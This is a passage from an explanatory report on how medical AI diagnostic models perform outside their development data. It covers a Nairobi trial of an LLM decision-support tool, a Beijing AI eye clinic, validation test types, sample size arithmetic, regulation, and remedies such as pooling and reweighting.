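A later randomised trial at the same network provided stronger evidence. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. A panel of physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

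Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ranges from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ones favour the tool. This may be because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the controls. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison mixes that difference with the effect of the tool. Adjusting for it is reasonable, but an estimate that changes direction after adjustment deserves extra caution.

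The trial was also too small to detect the benefit that the earlier study suggests. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. But even if every failure resulted from a wrong diagnosis and the tool prevented 16% of those misdiagnoses, failures would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need about 80,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, according to a standard calculation with the trial's allowance for differences between clinicians. Most primary care patients recover within two weeks anyway, even when a reviewer would find a mistake in their notes.

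Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes higher. The odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the groups did not clearly differ in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

Clinicians often didn't follow the model's advice in full. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. A more accurate model would not have helped much with alerts whose advice was already sound.

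The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. It covered only one private, urban network, which already audited its clinicians' work, so a clinic with weaker supervision might benefit more. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to perform better and treat their result as a benchmark for the models available at the time.

### An eye clinic in Beijing

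AI-TEC is an eye clinic in Beijing that researchers at Tsinghua University designed around AI. The main difficulty there was getting staff to use the software at all. Parker (2026), in *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients*, reports that the clinic has been treating patients with the system since November 2025. Ophthalmologists remain in charge, and five kinds of AI agent (programs that each do one part of the work) assist them. Piacente (2026), in *China crea una clínica oftalmológica gestionada por inteligencia artificial*, explains that one collects symptoms and history before the visit and another helps decide which examinations the patient needs. The others help with diagnosis, decisions and follow-up.

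At first the system was poor at recognising diseases such as glaucoma in eye images, although its developers had trained it on nearly 27,000 of them. Its AUC rose above 0.93 after ophthalmologists supplied 1,426 clear, carefully labelled images, according to NDTV's *China Just Let AI Run An Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*. The smaller set evidently helped, but the earlier images may have contributed too if the developers continued training the same model.

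An AUC for glaucoma also measures only how well software distinguishes patients who have the disease from those who don't. Parker points out that software tends to start from a disease, while doctors tend to start from a symptom. A patient with blurred vision needs to know the cause, which might be glaucoma, a cataract or the wrong glasses.

Five months after the launch, staff used the AI in only 41 of that month's 1,113 examinations (3.7%). It required too many clicks and too much typing. The researchers simplified it, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%). The timing suggests that the simpler design helped, but comparing two successive months can't rule out other causes, such as extra encouragement from managers.

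Even a very accurate system has limited benefit if staff rarely use it. If the system detected 90% of glaucoma cases among the patients it was used on (an invented figure), and staff chose those patients without regard to who had glaucoma, it would have detected about 3% of all glaucoma cases at the clinic in the first of those months and about 21% in the second. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would have added less than half a percentage point to the first month's figure.

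## How to find out whether a score will hold

Nobody could know how rarely staff at the Beijing eye clinic would use the software until the clinic opened. Tests can reveal most other failures earlier. These tests vary in cost and in how much their data differs from the data the developers started with.

### Six kinds of test

| Test | Patients | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Held back from the developer's own dataset | Overfitting | Shortcuts and anything else the whole dataset shares |
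| Temporal validation | Later patients at the same hospitals | Changes over time | Dependence on those hospitals' patients, devices or definitions |
| External validation | Patients from places or settings that supplied no training data | Shortcuts and definitions peculiar to the original hospitals | Shortcuts common to all hospitals, and accuracy anywhere else |
| Local validation | Past patients of the clinic that wants the model | Accuracy on that clinic's patients and equipment | Faults in live use, and later changes |
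| Silent trial | Current patients of that clinic, with the model's output hidden from staff | Faults in live data, such as a new file format | How staff respond to the output |
| Randomised trial | Current patients, assigned by chance to care with or without the model | Whether patients do better | Why they do or don't, and whether the result holds elsewhere |

The Perth study of ResAppDx was a temporal validation because it tested new children at the hospitals that had supplied the training data. It was also prospective, meaning that the researchers planned it before enrolling patients. This prevents anyone from picking old records that suit the model, but a prospective study at the training hospitals still doesn't test the model in a new setting.

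*Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* reviews models that predict a drop in blood pressure after a patient is anesthetized. Its results suggest that scores may depend on whether validation is temporal or external. Most temporal validations produced AUCs between 0.697 and 0.893, while the only model with a true external validation scored 0.654. These were different models, so the comparison is loose. One temporal validation, on 318 patients, gave an AUC of 1.000, which the reviewers attributed to overfitting, leakage or chance.

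A model can be tested at other hospitals but only in the same type of unit. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of AI for sepsis patients in intensive care, 27 of which reported external validation. Several trained a model on one public database and tested it on another, most often using MIMIC and eICU, which both hold records from American intensive-care units. Such a test can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut specific to one hospital, but it gives little idea of how well the model would work in an emergency department.

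Developers with data from several hospitals can get an early estimate of how much a model's accuracy varies between them. They train the model on all the hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) calls this internal-external validation. It gives one score per hospital instead of a single average. But if every hospital supplied only inpatient data, none of these scores measures accuracy on outpatients.

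### Silent and randomised trials

*The silent trial* describes a model that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. The model had an AUC of 0.90 in development. When the researchers ran it on new patients as they arrived, without showing clinicians the results, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. They found changes in the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

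No patient's care depended on the model while it was failing. Hiding the output also prevents it from influencing the diagnoses used to score it, which is why Dutta and colleagues hid their sepsis scores. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British evaluation of chest X-ray software, also hid the outputs and reviewed them afterwards. A silent trial still does not supply the correct diagnoses. If doctors X-ray only some of the coughing children, the researchers must either arrange X-rays for the rest or accept verification bias.

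There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University, found huge variation in how researchers conducted these trials and what they measured, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A hospital told that a product "passed a silent trial" therefore needs to ask how long the trial ran, which patients it included and what counted as a pass.

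Only a trial that lets staff act on the model's output can establish whether patients benefit. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that technical measures often fail to predict clinical impact. In the Nairobi trial, for example, reviewers rated the notes higher, but the trial did not show fewer treatment failures. Randomised trials are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as one way to choose which models to test in them.

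Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 such trials, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive main result. That figure can't be taken as the share of medical AI products that would help patients, because companies choose which products to put through a trial and journals publish successes more readily than failures.

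### Tests that need no new diagnoses

Diagnosing new patients is usually the expensive part of validation, so some researchers alter existing test cases instead. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, a program built on a language model. The developer tells it where an image model will be used, and it then runs the model on copies of the test images with changed brightness, zoom or compression. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under 50 cents.

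Modest changes in brightness lowered a well-known melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. ModelAuditor's plain-language summary described this as missing every third melanoma, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half, so someone should check the numbers behind such summaries. The warning was still sound, as the classifier's AUC was more than 15% lower on a separate collection of photographs with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions. The same approach would work for coughs if the audit added ward noise or imitated a cheaper microphone. But these audits test the recording conditions better than the patient mix, because a program can darken a photograph much more easily than it can turn severe pneumonia into mild pneumonia.

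A hospital can also try to estimate a model's accuracy from the model's confidence on the hospital's own patients. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) tested several such methods on a model that grades breast density on mammograms. The model's accuracy was 67% at the institutions in its dataset and 52% at an outside one. The best method's estimates were off by about 20 points on average, more than the 15-point drop they were meant to detect. Rescaling the model's confidence first cut the best method's error to about 8 points, but this requires access to the model's internal outputs, and Lu and colleagues expect that most commercial products won't provide it. A clinic still needs some confirmed diagnoses to know how accurate a model is.

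### How often accuracy falls, and by how much

The most direct evidence comes from reviews that compare the same model's internal and external scores. *Radiology artificial intelligence* found 77 studies that allowed this comparison, many of them from 2018 and 2019. Performance was 6% lower on average on external data, and individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 17 studies (22%), the loss was more than 10%. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external data and 24% lost more than 10%.

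Several newer reviews in other fields report small average drops in performance from internal to external tests. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* gives a pooled AUC of 0.839 for internal tests and 0.830 for external ones. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* gives AUCs of 0.91 and 0.88 for models that detect a mutation in brain tumours from scans, and chance could explain the difference. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reports a sensitivity of 77% internally and 73% externally, though it rates the certainty of the pooled internal figures as very low. It also reports that AUCs in external tests declined between 2019 and 2026, while internal ones rose slightly.

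*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports that lupus models had an average sensitivity of 92% in 20 studies with only internal validation and 90% in 9 studies with external validation. The two groups of studies tested different models, so the two-point gap does not measure how sensitivity changes when one model is used somewhere new. The review also gives a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a comparable new study's true sensitivity would be expected to fall. For external validation, that range is 32% to 99%, so the 90% average is a poor guide to the sensitivity a particular hospital will get from a lupus model.

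Most models never undergo external testing, and the ones that do may be those their developers trusted most. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* covers 110 models, 109 of which had undergone only internal testing. The remaining model had AUCs of 0.590 and 0.523 in two outside groups.

Models that analyse sound have done worse on outside data than many others. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, most of the models that used brain scans or brain-wave recordings kept nearly all their accuracy on outside data. Of two voice models with figures for both internal and outside data, one fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78 and the other from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.82. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested nine neural networks that detect heart murmurs. Their internal AUCs were all between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their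 results differed sharply from one another on two outside collections. Two simpler models with internal AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 scored 0.31 and 0.32 on one of the outside collections, well below chance.

### A childhood pneumonia model in Nanjing

A model published in *Scientific Reports* is an example of how easily readers can misjudge such a fall. It does not diagnose pneumonia, but predicts which children with pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* will develop liver injury. *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers studied 1,321 children at two hospitals in Nanjing, 55 of whom (4.2%) had liver injury. The best of ten models, a neural network using blood tests and age, had an AUC of 0.914 on its training data, 0.829 on its internal test set and 0.755 on 640 children at the other hospital.

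Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, either to regional practice or to a laboratory's usual values. Both hospitals are in the same city, so regional practice is a less likely cause. More than half of the fall from 0.914 to 0.755 occurred between the training and test sets, before the model was tested at the second hospital, so ordinary overfitting explains a good part of it.

The rest could be chance. If liver injury was equally common at both hospitals, about 27 of the 640 children had it. With that few cases, a standard approximation gives the AUC of 0.755 a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.86, which includes 0.829. The internal test set must have contained even fewer cases. The external result is a good reason not to rely on the 0.914, but it doesn't show that the model works worse at the second hospital than at the first.

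### What evidence authorised devices have

A regulator can authorise a device that has not passed an external validation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared up to 2023. Public documents described the study behind 368 of them (53%). Six of those studies were randomised trials. Among the studies with a reported data collection method, 83% used only existing records. Only 127 devices (18%) had information on study sites, and the median number of sites was four.

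*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of a clinical performance study for half the devices it covered. For a quarter, the documents explicitly stated that nobody had done one.

For the most recent count, which is stricter, Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and her colleagues searched trial registries and publications for all 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial and that researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

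None of these surveys directly counts external validations. A study at four sites may have used the same hospitals that supplied the training data, and a company may have run a good study without publishing it. But a clinic can use only the evidence it can see, and for about half of the devices, that evidence includes no description of a study.

### How many patients a study needs

A study plan starts from the precision the researchers want. For a sensitivity Se, the number of cases needed to estimate it to within d, with 95% confidence, is about

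n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

Suppose a company expects its cough app to have a sensitivity of 85% in outpatients and wants to measure it to within 10 points. It needs 49 children with pneumonia (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.01). If 8% of coughing outpatients have pneumonia, roughly the rate in the 2018 US trial, the company has to enrol about 613 children (49 / 0.08).

| Expected sensitivity and margin | Cases needed | Outpatients at 8% prevalence | Outpatients at 5% prevalence |
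|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, within 10 points | 49 | 613 | 980 |
| 85%, within 5 points | 196 | 2,450 | 3,920 |
| 63%, within 10 points | 90 | 1,125 | 1,800 |

The last row matters because planning for 85% assumes that the app works. If the true sensitivity is 63%, 49 cases would give a margin of error of about 13.5 points. That would still rule out 85%, but it would give only a rough estimate of how bad the app is.

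The 613 is also a minimum, because the number of children who have pneumonia will vary by chance. About half the time, 613 outpatients would include fewer than 49 cases. To have a 95% chance of reaching 49, the company would need about 760 children, or about 890 if 15% of recordings were unusable, as in the 2018 trial.

Estimating specificity takes far fewer patients. The 564 children without pneumonia among the original 613 would be enough to measure a specificity of 85% to within 3 percentage points.

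The studies behind authorised devices tend to be smaller than this. Among the 323 devices with a public sample size, the median was 300. At 8% prevalence, 300 outpatients would include 24 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% only to within 14 points. Some device studies get more cases by recruiting sick and healthy people separately, but that design inflates accuracy. A company could also reach 49 cases sooner by adding already diagnosed children from hospital wards, but it would then be measuring sensitivity in ward patients again.

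### One calculation for each care setting

The calculation assumes that all 613 children come from the setting of interest. If the company instead recruited them across settings in the same proportions as the 2018 US trial, and pneumonia was equally common in each setting, it would get about 24 cases from clinics and urgent care, 22 from emergency departments and 3 from wards. It would then know the overall sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, but the sensitivity in clinics and urgent care only to within 14, and it could barely estimate the sensitivity on wards.

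An overall figure can also be wrong for every setting. Suppose an app detects 90% of pneumonia cases in emergency departments and 60% in clinics, and two thirds of the study's cases come from emergency departments. The overall figure will be 80%, and a clinic that relies on it will miss 40% of cases instead of the 20% it expects. A company that wants to sell to both emergency departments and clinics therefore needs about 49 cases from each.

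A validation study should name the settings it will compare before anyone sees the results. If someone compares ten subgroups afterwards, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference by luck.

Even a large test set can contain too few cases of a disease to estimate a model's sensitivity precisely at each hospital. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a study of 166,943 emergency visits at eight facilities in New York, of which only 189 involved sepsis. The model identified 36% of these cases, and its sensitivity was lower in emergency departments outside the major referral hospitals. With 189 cases, the 95% interval around the overall 36% runs from about 29% to 43%. The facilities averaged 24 cases each, so separate estimates for each one would be very rough.

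TechTarget adds, correctly, that clinicians can be nearly certain a child does not have sepsis if the model gives no alert, because its negative predictive value is 99%. But that figure doesn't show that the model detects sepsis well. Only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so a program that never gave an alert would be right 99.9% of the time.

### What the reporting checklists ask

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their clinic only if the researchers describe the patients they studied. The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist has 40 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who follow it have to state where and when they found participants, and whether they enrolled consecutive patients, a random sample or whoever was convenient. They also report how severe the disease was in participants who had it, which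 other conditions the rest had, and whether the dataset reflects how the disease is distributed in the intended patients. If they test the system on external data, they have to assess how those data differ from the original data.

Knowing how severe the American cases were and what diagnoses the other children had would have helped readers estimate how much of ResAppDx's fall in accuracy came from the patient mix.

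Filling in the form does not guarantee that a study did everything on it. One completed copy, for a study of an audio-based model, lists no page number for the intended sample size or for any analysis of errors and fairness. STARD-AI has an item for reporting any analyses of how accuracy varied, but it doesn't require an analysis by care setting.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for prediction models, including those that estimate the probability that a patient already has a disease. Researchers who use it have to report the type of setting, such as primary care or hospital, and the number and location of the centres. They also have to identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility criteria, predictors and outcome.

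PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging other researchers' studies. Reviewers use its questions about participants and data sources to rate risk of bias and applicability separately. This separation helps because a study can be sound and still concern the wrong patients. Abdelhalim and colleagues judged the Perth study to be at low risk of bias, but a reviewer interested in walk-in clinics would have good reason to doubt its applicability. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* used PROBAST+AI to review 84 studies and found that only 11 included model development, internal validation and external validation.

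### What the FDA and the EU require

Of the 691 devices the FDA had cleared up to 2023, 668 went through its 510(k) pathway. The manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. It does not have to test clinical effectiveness prospectively, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. If the older device had weak evidence, the new one can inherit the weakness, and so can the next device that cites it. The De Novo pathway, for new kinds of device, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness, but only 20 of the 691 used it.

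The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers test on data that represent the intended patients and report results for relevant subgroups. These recommendations are not legally binding.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will legally require the data used to train, tune and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. Inpatient data could therefore be inadequate for an app meant for walk-in clinics. The article sets no minimum number of patients or sites and does not explicitly require external validation.

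These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. Kuhn and Buettner write that the AI Act and FDA guidance "now mandate" systematic auditing of high-risk medical AI, which is premature for the Act and too strong for the guidance. Until 2028, diagnostic software in the EU remains subject to the existing medical-device rules, which require manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation.

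### Is external validation the right goal?

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual advice to validate a model externally has the wrong goal, because one good external result is not enough to call a model validated. Patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so researchers should expect a model's performance to vary and try to find out by how much. The lupus models, with their prediction interval of 32% to 99%, support this view.

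Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and keeps testing it afterwards. Their letter in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), argues that external validation has in practice become the final test because hardly anyone does the studies of real use that should follow it. A good result at a hospital in Brisbane doesn't show that the model will work at one in Ohio.

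In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön expect models to be produced on an industrial scale, which worries them, and they want more credit for the people who check them. This is a strong argument for keeping external validation as a filter. If three hospitals have already found that an app detects only 63% of pneumonia cases, three hundred others don't need to test it.

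Hellmeier and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their framework, a model must pass at least one external test before certification. Each hospital then tests it on its own past records, and repeats the test on a fixed schedule, after events such as a change of equipment, and whenever monitoring suggests that the data have shifted. They admit that this is practical only if hospitals can obtain the true diagnoses with reasonable effort, ideally automatically, and that there may be too few cases of rare outcomes. A hospital can stop using a poor model but needs the manufacturer to repair it. Three of the four work for x-cardiac, a Berlin company, so they have a commercial as well as an academic view of what manufacturers can manage.

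Sepsis models suit this plan because hospitals already record most of what they need to identify sepsis. A small clinic with a cough app would find the plan much harder to carry out. If it sees five coughing children a week, it would need almost two and a half years to see 613, and it would have to arrange a reference diagnosis for each child, which it would not normally do. The company might have replaced the software by then. Ten similar clinics could pool their patients and finish in about 12 weeks, but they would get an average for the group, and the ten may differ, as Van Calster and colleagues argue.

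A small clinic can still check specificity on its own. To estimate a specificity of 85% to within 10 points, it needs 49 children without pneumonia, whom it would see in about 11 weeks. That would usually be enough to detect a specificity as low as the 62% in the 2018 US trial.

Counting the app's positive answers is easier still and needs no diagnoses. A clinic that expected about 22 positive answers among its first 100 children, as in Perth, but got about 40, as in the US trial, could be confident that the difference was not due to chance. More pneumonia would also be an unlikely explanation, because 35% of the children would need to have it to produce that many positive answers if the app were as accurate as it was in Perth. The count would not show whether the cause was the patients, the phone or the software, and a normal count would not prove that the app was flagging the right children.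 But it would take the clinic only 20 weeks, and a result like the one in the US trial would be reason enough to stop using the app and call the manufacturer.

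## What better data and model adjustment can fix

A clinic that gets far more positive results than it expected can stop using the app, but how to fix it depends on the cause. Recording more outpatients helps if the software was trained on too few of them, but not if two panels disagree about what counts as pneumonia.

| Failure | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients of the intended kind | Collect data in the target setting | Signs that the recording doesn't contain |
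| Data from too few hospitals or devices | Pool data from more sites | The site may become a new cue |
| The right patients, in the wrong proportions | Reweight the data | Groups with few or no cases |
| A different prevalence | Label-shift correction | A change in severity |
| Wrong probabilities or threshold at one site | Recalibrate locally | Poor ranking of patients |
| Findings that mean something different at one site | Retrain locally | Too few local cases |
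| An input unlike any in the training data | Abstain | Misleading inputs that look familiar |
| Changes after launch | Monitor | New definitions, unless someone keeps diagnosing patients |

### DeepBreath: training on outpatients

For *DeepBreath*, Heitmann, Glangetas and colleagues (2023) collected outpatient data from the start, using an electronic stethoscope instead of a phone. They recruited 572 children under 16 at the outpatient departments of six hospitals in five countries and recorded each child's breathing at eight points on the chest before any treatment. Of these, 114 had pneumonia, 293 had bronchiolitis or a wheezing illness, and 165 were controls who had come for other complaints and had no respiratory symptoms.

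A neural network scores each recording, and a logistic regression combines each child's eight scores into one result. The researchers trained a separate model for each diagnosis on 403 children from Geneva and Porto Alegre, Brazil. They tested the models on 169 children from Senegal, Cameroon and Morocco.

| Model for | AUC in Switzerland and Brazil (cross-validation) | AUC in Senegal, Cameroon and Morocco |
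|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Wheezing illness | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Bronchiolitis | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Sensitivity for pneumonia changed little, from 51% in the first two countries to 47% in the other three, but the model missed about half the cases in both groups. The wheezing score fell steeply even though all the children were outpatients.

The external pneumonia result depends mostly on one hospital. Of the 49 African children with pneumonia, 44 came from Yaoundé in Cameroon, and none came from the Moroccan hospitals. The AUC compares children who have pneumonia with children who don't, and about 64% of these pairs match a Yaoundé child who has pneumonia with a child from another hospital who doesn't. The model was not trained on any Yaoundé recordings, so it could not have learned to associate that hospital with pneumonia, but local background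 noise could still have raised or lowered its scores.

The controls also make the specificity of 84% look better than it would be in use. Controls made up about half of the African children without pneumonia. If the model correctly ruled out pneumonia in all of them, it did so in only about 67% of the children who had some other respiratory illness. Heitmann and colleagues point out that doctors have no reason to listen to the lungs of a child without respiratory symptoms. They say this to excuse their combined four-diagnosis model for often misclassifying controls in Africa, but it is also a reason to leave controls out when calculating specificity.

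Doctors could also diagnose pneumonia from crackles they heard through a stethoscope, so the model may partly have learned to agree with their hearing.

*DeepBreath* leaves open whether outpatient data would fix a cough app or whether mild pneumonia is too hard to detect by sound. Only 65 of the training children had pneumonia, and the researchers did not train an inpatient version for comparison. According to EPFL's *DeepBreath*, the team's next major task is to repeat the study on more patients with a new stethoscope, since all the recordings so far came from one brand.

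### Would BREATH repeat the selection problem?

The BREATH proposal, published by Stop Pneumonia, describes a much larger collection of children's coughs. Researchers would enrol 7,000 children aged 1 to 59 months at five large referral hospitals in India, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Uganda. Staff would record each child for 15 minutes, perform a lung ultrasound, take swabs and follow up two weeks later. Panels of paediatricians and radiologists would make the reference diagnoses, and other teams could then use the data to build algorithms.

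The planned mix of patients suggests that recruiting at referral hospitals would only partly repeat the mistake of training on inpatients. Any child with a cough or difficulty breathing in the past 24 hours could join, unless they were on a ventilator or too unstable. Based on the hospitals' past records, the planners expect 85% of the children to have only an upper respiratory illness, compared with roughly two thirds in the 2018 US trial of ResAppDx.

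The children with pneumonia are a greater concern. Village health workers may treat mild cases, so only children who get worse reach the referral hospital. The data could then contain plenty of ordinary colds but too few mild pneumonias, which would help specificity more than sensitivity. Verification bias is also possible because doctors would order X-rays only where local guidelines called for them, though the ultrasound and the follow-up should reveal some of the missed cases.

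Researchers could measure this problem by recording whether each child was referred, and reduce it by adding a few primary-care clinics. Studies in such clinics are feasible. According to a registry copy at Tundra Space, the LaLeLa Lung Study is to test an AI stethoscope on children aged 2 to 59 months at a primary-care clinic in Cape Town.

BREATH does not appear to have gone ahead in its proposed form, but a similar project has. The Gates Foundation gave Qure.ai, a partner in the proposal, a four-month feasibility grant of $105,104 in April 2025, according to the foundation's *Qure.ai Technologies Inc* (2025). Qure.ai's page on *BREATHE* describes a 23-month project, also funded by the foundation, that began in October 2025 and involves 15,000 to 18,000 participants in India, South Africa and Nigeria. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai receives grant from Gates Foundation for AI POCUS* reports total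 funding of nearly $8.2 million.

BREATHE includes adults and tuberculosis, and its main planned product is software that reads lung ultrasound. The open database will also contain cough and lung recordings, according to *Qure.ai secures major global health grant to build AI-powered point-of-care ultrasound* (2026). The project aims for 3,500 confirmed cases of tuberculosis or pneumonia, about a fifth of its participants. Such a high share helps with training, but anyone testing a model for primary care on these data would have to allow for it.

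ResApp has also studied children in emergency departments again, on a far smaller scale. Syfrah's *NCT06156436* (2023) describes a study of ResAppDx v2.0 that aimed to enroll 75 children at five British hospitals. If 8% of them had pneumonia, as in the US trial, the study would have six cases. The registry entry lists the study as completed but gives no results.

### When pooling hospitals helps

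Training on data from more hospitals exposes a model to more patients and more kinds of equipment. It can also introduce a shortcut the model can exploit, as Zech and colleagues showed with pneumonia X-rays.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding a second hospital's data does more harm than good. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one network on X-rays from a single hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital and a second one, then tested both networks on new patients from the two hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and compared the networks' accuracy in whichever group did worst.

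Adding the second hospital lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because the added films came from one of the two hospitals in the test. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose among patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell among the others, as would happen if the network had learned to recognise the hospital. The other ten may have a simpler cause. Adding mostly healthy patients lowers the probability of disease a model gives every patient, so it misses more disease if the threshold stays the same.

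Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, but it rarely helped with pneumonia and often did harm. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on which hospital the data came from when the disease is easy to see. Part of the benefit came simply from having more data. When the researchers cut the pooled data to the size of the single hospital's dataset, accuracy in the worst group fell in 51% of comparisons.

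The usual precaution is to discard films until the disease is equally common at each hospital. Compton and colleagues found that this often helps, but that it is unreliable in the cases where pooling had done harm and leaves less data for training. Heitmann and colleagues found that their network could tell recording locations apart, so they took a similar precaution and sampled recordings from the different locations in a balanced way during training.

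Pooling is therefore most promising when all the hospitals supply both sick and healthy patients in similar proportions and diagnose them by the same rules. Developers can check the result by leaving each hospital out of training in turn and testing the model on its patients.

### Reweighting, and its limits

If the training data contain the right kinds of patients in the wrong proportions, developers can give each patient a weight:

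w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

Here x is a patient's characteristics, p_target(x) is how common they are among the intended patients, and p_train(x) is how common they are in the data. The same weights can correct a test score or multiply each patient's contribution to the loss during training.

Suppose a test set has 100 children with pneumonia, 90 from wards and 10 from clinics. The app's future cases will be 20% from wards and 80% from clinics. Each ward child therefore gets a weight of 0.20/0.90 = 0.22, and each clinic child a weight of 0.80/0.10 = 8. The app detects 81 of the ward cases and 6 of the clinic cases.

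| | Cases | Detected | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards | 90 | 81 | 0.22 | 20 | 18 |
| Clinics | 10 | 6 | 8 | 80 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 87 | | 100 | 66 |

Weighting lowers the estimated sensitivity from 87% to 66%, which is the right correction if these ten clinic children are typical. But if the app had detected one more of them, the estimate would have been 74%. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each child's weight, is a common measure of how much information weighted data contain. Here it is about 16, so the 100 children provide only as much information as about 16 children from the right mix, and the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way.

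If the data included no clinic children, p_train(x) would be zero for that group and the weight would be undefined. The ward cases alone would show only that the sensitivity is between 18% (if the app misses every clinic case) and 98% (if it detects them all).

Weighting causes the same problem in training. Each clinic child would count 36 times as much as a ward child in the loss, and a flexible network can memorise ten children. Guan and colleagues point out more generally that a model cannot reliably handle inputs far outside the range of its training data.

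The Perth study of ResAppDx was close to this limit because it had only about three pneumonia cases from ambulatory care. Reweighting it to the US mix would have made about half of the sensitivity estimate depend on those cases.

Weights also correct only the characteristics that someone has recorded, which may not include severity.

### Recalibrating and retraining at the new site

A hospital with some diagnosed patients of its own can adjust the model's output. One standard method fits two numbers, a and b:

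new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

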